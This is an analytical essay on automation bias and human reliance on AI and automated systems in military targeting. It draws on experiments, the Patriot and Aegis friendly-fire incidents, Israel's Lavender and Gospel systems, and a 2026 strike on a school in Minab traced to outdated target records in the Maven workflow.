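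The labels had no statistically significant effect on trainees' decisions, though a larger experiment might still find a modest one. With clear footage, trainees decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. With poor footage, they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for correct labels and 66.7 percent for none. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped anyone, so this odd order mainly reflects noise in the results from 27 people.

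In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. This explains the results for clips in which they could see what was happening, but it fits badly with the results for clips of the camera, which had an unusual shape. According to the model in the fuller paper, trainees who saw a person in military clothing with a rifle and a wrong label made the correct decision, to shoot, about 94 percent of the time. When the same person carried the camera, they correctly held fire only about 32 percent of the time. The paper also describes the trainees as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with their shooting roughly two-thirds of the people who held a camera.

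The trainees' own judgment was so poor on these camera clips that an accurate label could have helped most here. Yet the model implies that a correct label hardly improved their decisions, and most of them remained confident when they were wrong. The clips therefore suggest that the trainees disregarded information they needed and that could have prevented wrongful shootings.

The trainees had good reason to disregard the AI's labels, though, even the correct ones. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and half of the labels they saw were wrong. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether a person is armed, a source that is right half the time provides no information. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose a reliability of 80 percent for future experiments. Trainees who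 followed such labels in the camera clips would be right about 80 percent of the time instead of about a third.

The trainees did feel that the labels had influenced them. With poor footage, 45 percent of responses to wrong labels described the effect on the decision as negative, and 22 percent described it as positive. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the positive answers probably came from people who had already misjudged the scene and then saw a label that matched their judgment. This resembles the false confirmation that pathologists showed, but the evidence here is what the trainees said about their decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

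### Whether participants could catch the errors

The experiments differ a great deal in what participants could check the advice against.

| Experiment | What participants could compare with the advice | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; *What is Human in Judgment?*, easier rounds | Enough of the aircraft to identify it, seen for a few seconds | Changing a first answer |
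| The same two, harder rounds | An aircraft with one identifying feature hidden | Changing a first answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about the target, with added detail in one experiment | Willingness to approve a strike |
| Marchand and colleagues | A reliability figure for each source | Choosing the human's or the AI's image |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The person and the object on video | Shooting or holding fire |

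Only the easier aircraft rounds and the Australian clips gave participants visible evidence that could prove the machine wrong. The West Point analysis rightly left out the harder rounds, in which nobody could have verified the advice. Checking was difficult even in the easier rounds. The sample advice screen in the paper's appendix contains only text, so participants apparently had to compare the advice with their memory of an aircraft they had seen for 7 or 10 seconds. The French experiment had no error to find, because the researchers had balanced each pair of images so that neither looked more likely to be the target.

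Most of these experiments also left out the usual reason people stop checking, a long run of good advice. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had first seen ten correct ones. By contrast, the advice in the aircraft experiments was right about half the time, as were the labels that the Australian trainees saw. Participants in the aircraft test rounds received no feedback, so they could not learn how good the adviser was. The Australian trainees saw mistakes early and often. A fielded targeting system that is right 97 percent of the time would expose its users to far fewer mistakes.

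The sessions were also short. The French aircrew made 64 choices of up to five seconds each, or little more than five minutes of decisions at most. The Australian trainees watched about four minutes of clips, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. None of the participants had been awake all night, or had used a system for six months and found that checking it was a waste of time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues name the lack of fatigue as a limitation, and some of their participants said they felt no urgency.

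None of the experiments measured errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem that the AI does not mention. The aircraft experiments could not measure them because participants who received no advice could not revise their answer. The Australian clips without labels don't test for them either, because the trainees knew that the software was giving them no help. A proper test would label several people in a crowded scene and leave out the one with the rifle. Distrust probably protects people least against omissions, because an officer can doubt every recommendation he receives and still never think about a target or a school that is missing from his screen.

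The participants also decided alone, with no commander waiting for an answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure might show no automation bias when tested individually, but his unit would still be relying on the algorithm too much. The paper suggests studying this with experiments on whole teams.

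These experiments are good evidence that military people don't automatically defer to every machine. The Israeli and French results suggest that some of them give a machine less weight than a human source, at least when both are new to them and the stakes seem high. But people who distrust an unfamiliar system on the first day could still over-rely on it a year later. The experiments therefore can't confirm or rule out the over-reliance reported before the Minab school strike, because the staff there were working in a real war with a system already in service.

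## How design, doctrine and training change reliance

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system came to rely on it much more over two decades, largely because the Army changed its guidance. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, automatic mode was the official default.

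In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the change to the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Afterwards the Army grew complacent. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect.

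Patriot's automatic mode took its firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a fast-approaching object is unlikely to be friendly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners. Using it against Scuds could show how well it handled them, but not whether it could tell a missile from a returning friendly aircraft.

### Two services with similar machines

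The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation can shape its people's reliance on a machine.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire without approval? | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, under a setting called Auto-Special |
| Usual practice | Automatic by default, under the 2002 guidance | Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
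| Who may engage | A higher headquarters gives authority, but a battery may fire in self-defence | On one cruiser in 1988, only the captain and the tactical action officer |
| Training | Rote drills that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system | Warnings that equipment fails, with responsibility placed on the crew |

The comparison is imperfect because the two services have different missions and crews. But both machines can fire by themselves, so the Navy's preference for human decisions was a choice.

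Teaching crews to doubt a machine does not always make them hold fire. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that this equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews they must assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

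1. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the crew did not know.
2. The pilot began his descent. The aircraft's path now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those that Iraq was known to have.
3. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them.
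4. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. It could not use the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded it.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

The crew launched the missile, so a human was in the loop. They followed their training and the rules of engagement, and US investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile, and they had few ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio link with a neighbouring battery. The Army was therefore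 responsible for much of the over-reliance, because it had trained the crew to trust the system and then sent them to war without the means to check it.

Commanders now wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Hawley describes how this improvised safeguard failed in April.

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
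2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The tactical director either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. The launch needed a human action, but the person who took it did not realise he was approving anything. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

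The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. They were probably all looking at tracks from the same type of system, in which case their agreement was weak confirmation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But two of its eleven engagements, nearly one in five, were mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one in every 20,000 flights by mistake. When real targets are so rare compared with friendly flights, even a very accurate system produces alarms that its crew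 should doubt.

The board asked for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, an Army laboratory team blamed the designers for automating functions without considering the effect on human performance, which it called "undisciplined automation", and the crews for misusing the result. Hawley later wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic operation. The U.S. Army Research Institute also supported the development of computer lessons that show new Patriot crew members how experts handle ill-defined problems, a skill that rote drills do not teach.

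### What Aegis knew about Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy's preference for human judgment did not prevent a far deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The case is often cited as the opposite of the Patriot shootdowns, because the crew supposedly ignored a correct system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but does not confirm Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis also identified it as civilian.

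The encounter lasted about seven minutes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and turned so sharply that loose equipment fell from the desks.

1. The radar detected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required.
2. Another operator saw a military IFF code on a separate display and announced an F-14 fighter. He had probably left the display set to the area around the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.
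3. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.
4. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 miles away, but he held off.
5. A sailor began to report that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb.
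6. Rogers turned the firing key, less than four minutes after he had first learned of the aircraft.

The ship's data tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily and that the only IFF code Aegis itself received from it was Mode III, which airliners send but military aircraft can send too. This evidence should have raised doubts about the F-14 report, although it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types, and that people still had to make that judgment. The crew supplied the incorrect identity labels in the system.

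The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave no advice for the crew to reject. The crew members relied too much on one another. The air-warfare adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The F-14 report began when an operator trusted his display, which showed a code that probably came from a different aircraft.

The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis. Among the senior officers who reviewed their work, the chairman doubted that the false altitude reports determined Rogers's decision, while the head of US Central Command thought the last one might have been pivotal.

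Design and organisation made the altitude mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. He had also moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally provided a second check.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing. Two of the frigate's sailors recalled taking it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

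### Airbus, Boeing and the last word in the cockpit

Airliner makers must decide whether the pilot or the software has final control when the two conflict. Kahn and colleagues describe two approaches. Airbus sets hard limits, so the software blocks any control input that would damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. Boeing sets soft limits, so the software warns the pilot, who can override it even if this takes the aircraft outside the range Boeing considers safe. Hard limits protect passengers from a pilot's mistake, while soft limits let a pilot act when the software is wrong or the designers did not foresee the situation.

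Both companies' aircraft have strong safety records, so neither answer is clearly better. What pilots know about the software may matter more. Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 MAX to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it properly, so they did not know enough about it when they needed to override it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

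Targeting software involves the same choice. A hard limit could block any strike on a listed hospital, while a soft limit would display a warning and let the commander proceed. The hard limit is safer as long as the list is right. But staff who know that the software blocks protected sites may stop asking whether an unlisted building should be on the list.

### How skills fade

Automation that protects people from their mistakes can also deprive them of practice. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot switched off. Despite repeated stall warnings, the crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. Some analysts blamed years of dependence on automation. Kahn and colleagues also point to the many confusing alerts, so the crash does not show how much skill the pilots had lost.

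In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 747 with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed.

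Targeting staff need those mental skills far more than they need a pilot's manual skills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the mental skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

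The closest medical parallel is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video of the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors then used the software for some examinations but not others. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software, a fall of about a fifth.

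The study does not prove that the software caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, compared with 795), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. If the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but fallen into the habit of waiting for a mark to appear, which might be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

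The finding probably carries over best to analysts who search drone video, since they also look for small objects on a screen while software draws boxes around some of them. It is weaker evidence about how people judge whether a target is lawful or choose a weapon. Analysts could also fare worse than the doctors did, because a laboratory can examine the tissue a doctor removes, whereas an analyst may never learn what was in a building. The doctors had learned to search without AI. An analyst who has used it since his first day may never have had that skill, and a comparison of his work before and after would then find no loss.

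### Working without the system

A jammed unit can at least tell that it has lost something. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where an enemy has cut communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that in those conditions current AI is most dangerously fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias, and no human is in a position to step in. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a milder version of this problem. They knew they were poorly connected, but nobody had given them a more cautious way to fight in that state.

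A system that keeps running on bad data is harder to deal with than one that stops, because its operators don't know to switch to another method. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed just behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment and that its data link was unreliable. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was down, so a missing reply caused by the fault looked like evidence of an enemy missile.

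The Navy's investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to him. But they also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and that people further up the chain of command could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

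A unit can also lose a system that works well, for instance in a dispute between a government and its supplier, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows. Knowing the old methods would help but might not be enough. In the Army's exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a 2,000-strong operation. Without Maven, they could do perhaps one percent of that operation's work, even if they remembered the old methods perfectly. Their commander would have to find more people, strike far fewer targets or accept much weaker checks, and the pressure of war makes weaker checks more likely.

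Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that the Pentagon should slow the retirement of proven stand-alone equipment and bring back some training in the skills that software has displaced. This takes money and time, and equipment that nobody practises with is of little use. Yee-Kuang Heng suggests that links with other agencies and intelligence-sharing partners may also reduce the risk from lost skills. A partner can help only if it does not depend on the same software. A commander could use regular exercises with the system switched off to find out how many targets his staff can properly check without it, then set that number as the limit for when it fails.

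## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of those targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other totals range from just over 150 to 182, the figure reported by Iranian state media.

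US Central Command (Centcom) used Maven as a central tool in running the American campaign, and Pentagon investigators have reportedly found that some Centcom staff relied on the system too much.

### How a building becomes a target in Maven

Maven usually detects a truck-mounted missile launcher through a camera, but it gets a naval base's location from a database, since planners know where the base is years in advance. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), outlines the process before the attack on Iran.

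1. *Record.* Intelligence analysts enter the site in the military's official database, with a label for what it is and who uses it.
2. *Combine.* Maven takes in the record and puts it on one screen with its other data, such as satellite images.
3. *Propose and rank.* The software helps staff assess how well each site fits the aims of the operation and produces a list of proposed targets.
4. *Review.* The list goes to people. By tradition these include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and finally the crew that launches the weapon.

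The ranking depends entirely on the label in the record. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was high on Centcom's list, so a site labelled as belonging to it was a sensible choice for the first day. An officer who sees the site among the recommended targets may assume that somebody has checked it, but the recommendation adds no evidence about what stands there now.

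Staff used to need hours to prepare a target list, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. That probably left fewer chances for someone to notice the play markings on the ground and question whether the site was a naval base.

Maven's accuracy at recognising objects has limited relevance to the Minab strike, because the error was in the record of what the two-storey building was for. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather. Those figures are old, and even a perfect vision model would not have corrected the record unless someone had asked it to compare the record with a new picture.

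The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. That is close to the number US forces hit, but it doesn't show that the model found those targets, since it may have selected many of them from lists that people had drawn up long before. Anthropic is in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its technology.

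### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry, according to the Arms Control Association. That averages about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's number. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

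Nobody has published how many people reviewed those targets. If 20 reviewers, the number in the Army's Maven cell, were on duty at all times, they would have 28,800 minutes a day (20 × 24 × 60) to divide among the targets.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Minutes per reviewer if two people check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 84 | 42 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 29 | 14 |
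| 5,000 (hypothetical) | 6 | 3 |

The calculation generously assumes that 20 reviewers are always at their desks and do nothing else, which would take about 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Still, 29 minutes would probably have been enough in Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. A reviewer could do such a search in a minute or two, but would need some reason to do it.

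The table also makes the first day look more rushed than it was, because staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand. If the same 20 reviewers had spread 1,000 targets over ten days of preparation, they would have had nearly five hours for each.

Target files prepared in advance go out of date, though, and updating them can take much longer than reading them. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes how US intelligence set out in 2017 to update several thousand old targets in North Korea. It had to order new satellite images and gather other intelligence, and the critical part of the work took more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000, the analysts finished about eight targets a day at best. Software that can propose 1,000 targets in a day doesn't speed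 up that work unless somebody also uses it to find the files that need updating.

The number of targets has not brought the result the US government wanted, either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A commander could check every recommendation carefully and still make that mistake, because the software identifies targets but does not show whether striking them will help win the war.

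### Lavender, Gospel and the supply of targets in Gaza

Israel had used AI to produce targets in large numbers before the Iran war. Its army used the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day.

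The best-known account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They told him the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

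If that error rate applied to the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women among them and miss every wrongly marked man. The officer who reviewed the targets said he contributed nothing beyond this check.

The Israeli army disputes this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts may be compatible, because an army can require an independent examination that an officer with dozens of names to clear reduces to 20 seconds. But Abraham's sources were few and anonymous, so they cannot establish how common such brief checks were. The *Black Box Warfare* experiments don't settle the question either. They found Israeli personnel less willing to approve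 strikes based on intelligence from a machine, but the participants had no queue of names to clear and no superior asking for more targets.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that a larger supply of lawful targets weakens restraint, even if every approval is careful. An army that can find only 50 targets a year has to stop when it runs out, whatever its lawyers would allow. Under the law, commanders must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military gain, and they normally do this one attack at a time. If each strike passes that test but has a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian, a campaign of 100 strikes would kill about ten civilians and one of 10,000 would kill about 1,000, even though no reviewer should have rejected any of the strikes.

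A commander with a long list can also drop the targets near homes, which he might have struck if he had no others. But if his superiors judge him by the number of targets hit, as Feldstein suggests has become common, he will probably strike the extra targets as well instead of using them to be more selective.

### How the school kept its military label

The school in Minab stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The change of use had been visible in satellite images for about a decade.

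- *2013.* Satellite images show the building inside the same compound as the base.
- *2016 to 2017.* A fence goes up between the two, and the school gets its own entrance.
- *2018.* An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
- *2019.* A US intelligence analyst notices changes at the site and writes remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool has no connection to the official targeting database.
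- *The following years.* Others review the same building several more times, and nobody corrects the database.
- *December 2025.* Images show dozens of people in the yard, apparently playing, according to Sofokleous10's *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting.
- *Late February 2026.* The site goes into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and comes out as a recommended target for the first day.
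- *28 February 2026.* Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

The missiles hit the coordinates Centcom had set. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in March that Centcom had based those coordinates on outdated information.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said MIDB had long-standing deficiencies. Its replacement, MARS, automates more of the work but is years behind schedule, so MIDB is still the authoritative source in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine.

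MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists, which name the places that US forces must not attack. This made the mistake much harder to catch, because a reviewer who checked the Minab target against the no-strike list was comparing one part of the database with another. If the database listed the building only as a naval facility, the check would have found no conflict, and software that blocks strikes on listed sites would not have blocked this one.

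The failure of the repeated reviews is harder to explain. According to The New York Times, the analyst who noticed the school told one other person, and targeting staff later worked from seven-year-old imagery. Even an image that old would have shown the fence and perhaps the painted walls. Reviewers may have been looking for other things, such as damage or new military construction. They may also have read the label first and seen a naval facility with a football pitch, much as pathologists in the experiments kept a wrong estimate when the computer agreed with it. Either could happen without AI, since a label that a colleague typed years ago can influence reviewers in the same way.

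Staff shortages contributed too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Aydogan (2026), citing CNN, reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the analysts available before the war updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This order was defensible, because a launcher that has moved can kill someone, while a naval building stays where it is. But a building's use can change even if its location doesn't, and a fixed site that has dropped down the queue for ten years could have become a school in that time.

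### Warnings that commanders set aside

Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN in July 2026 that the targeting systems marked certain Iranian records as years out of date and in need of another check. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the systems as MIDB and MARS. Staff could add a marked site to the strike list only if a senior officer approved. Senior commanders approved some of these sites, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike on the school.

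The arrangement resembles Boeing's soft limits, in which software warns the pilot and the pilot may proceed. Such a limit works if warnings are rare enough for each to get some attention. Here much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the warnings were probably common. A commander who sees the same notice on hundreds of records is only reminded that his database is old, and can't tell which of the targets is a school. Refusing every flagged target would remove a large part of the attack that the president had ordered, and checking them all could take months.

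That helps explain the decision but does less to excuse it. He could have asked for a quick look at the marked sites in or near towns, or left the fixed ones for the second week, since a naval building with an old file would still have been there.

Another check, the Pentagon's work to reduce civilian harm, had lost most of its staff. The Biden administration built up teams for this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These teams map where civilians live and work around a target, estimate who will be present and suggest ways to strike that are less dangerous to civilians. About 200 people once did this work across the Pentagon, around 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the total by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a handful of the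 posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Officials who took part in the investigation said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. They attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not required.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but mapping a target's civilian surroundings is the check most directly aimed at this kind of mistake, and the school operated openly beside the base. The number of reviewers also mattered. If a review takes one hour per target, one person working eight hours a day needs 125 working days to review 1,000 targets. Ten people need about 12, which fits into the preparation for a war.

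Pentagon doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target, including new images and disagreements about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the first day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted Minab. If it did, the officials missed the fence, the entrance and the analyst's remarks.

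Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) points out that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several sources of intelligence, taking advice on the civilian surroundings and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. At Minab, the intelligence was old and the advisers were absent, so there was little evidence except the target's label to confirm that it was lawful.

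### Human error or reliance on AI

Members of Congress quickly suspected that AI had played a role in the strike. Within two weeks, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon, and the House letter asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. In the Oman Observer's version of the newspaper's reporting, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officials initially said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to the kind of human mistake common in war. Semafor's sources also blamed humans, not AI.

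Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation instead emphasized to Bloomberg an accumulation of small failures, including old intelligence, a compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian protection. They also said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven because they expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this.

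Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of what tools like Maven do often differs from the contract.

The three accounts can all be true. In March, officials traced the wrong information to people who had failed to update a record. The investigators explained why nobody caught the error. Palantir addressed whether its product had malfunctioned, and a system that was never meant to detect old records has not malfunctioned when it misses one. Over-reliance on AI is itself a human error, so blaming humans does not rule out that AI played a part.

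Each source also has interests to protect. In March the Pentagon was defending its push to adopt AI in the middle of a war. Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract for Maven. Officers who approved the target would look better if the software had misled them, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg did so anonymously. Whatever the sources' motives, Palantir's defence is weakened by the fact that it gave Maven the ability to re-check the intelligence behind a target after the strike. This suggests that Centcom's staff had a reasonable idea of what such a system should do, even if they were wrong about what Maven did.

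CNN's and Bloomberg's stories are harder to reconcile. If the targeting databases already contained warnings about old data, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide them. The warnings may not have appeared on Maven's screens. Or different people may have been involved, and a commander may have approved a record that had a warning and passed it on with no warning visible. Staff further along would then have seen an approved target without a warning and been reassured. No public evidence shows whether either of these happened.

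The Minab strike might have happened without any AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had picked the building, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that none of the databases used to validate targets listed the embassy at its correct location, and that nobody noticed at any stage of the review. The close resemblance to Minab suggests that bad records and circular checks are enough to cause such a disaster, and that Maven probably contributed by increasing the number of targets moving through the process and strengthening the staff's belief that something was checking them.

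### Mainly an error of omission

On the evidence so far, Minab was mainly an error of omission. The record was out of date, and staff expected the system to flag outdated records. It apparently did not, and they missed the problem. A closer look at the screen would not have revealed the error, so someone would have had to question the record without a prompt from the software.

The strike also involved an error of commission, because Maven's process recommended the site as a first-day target and people acted on the recommendation. But the recommendation was wrong only because of the missing information. An officer who distrusted Maven and asked it to justify the choice might have received a good account of the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces and why they mattered.

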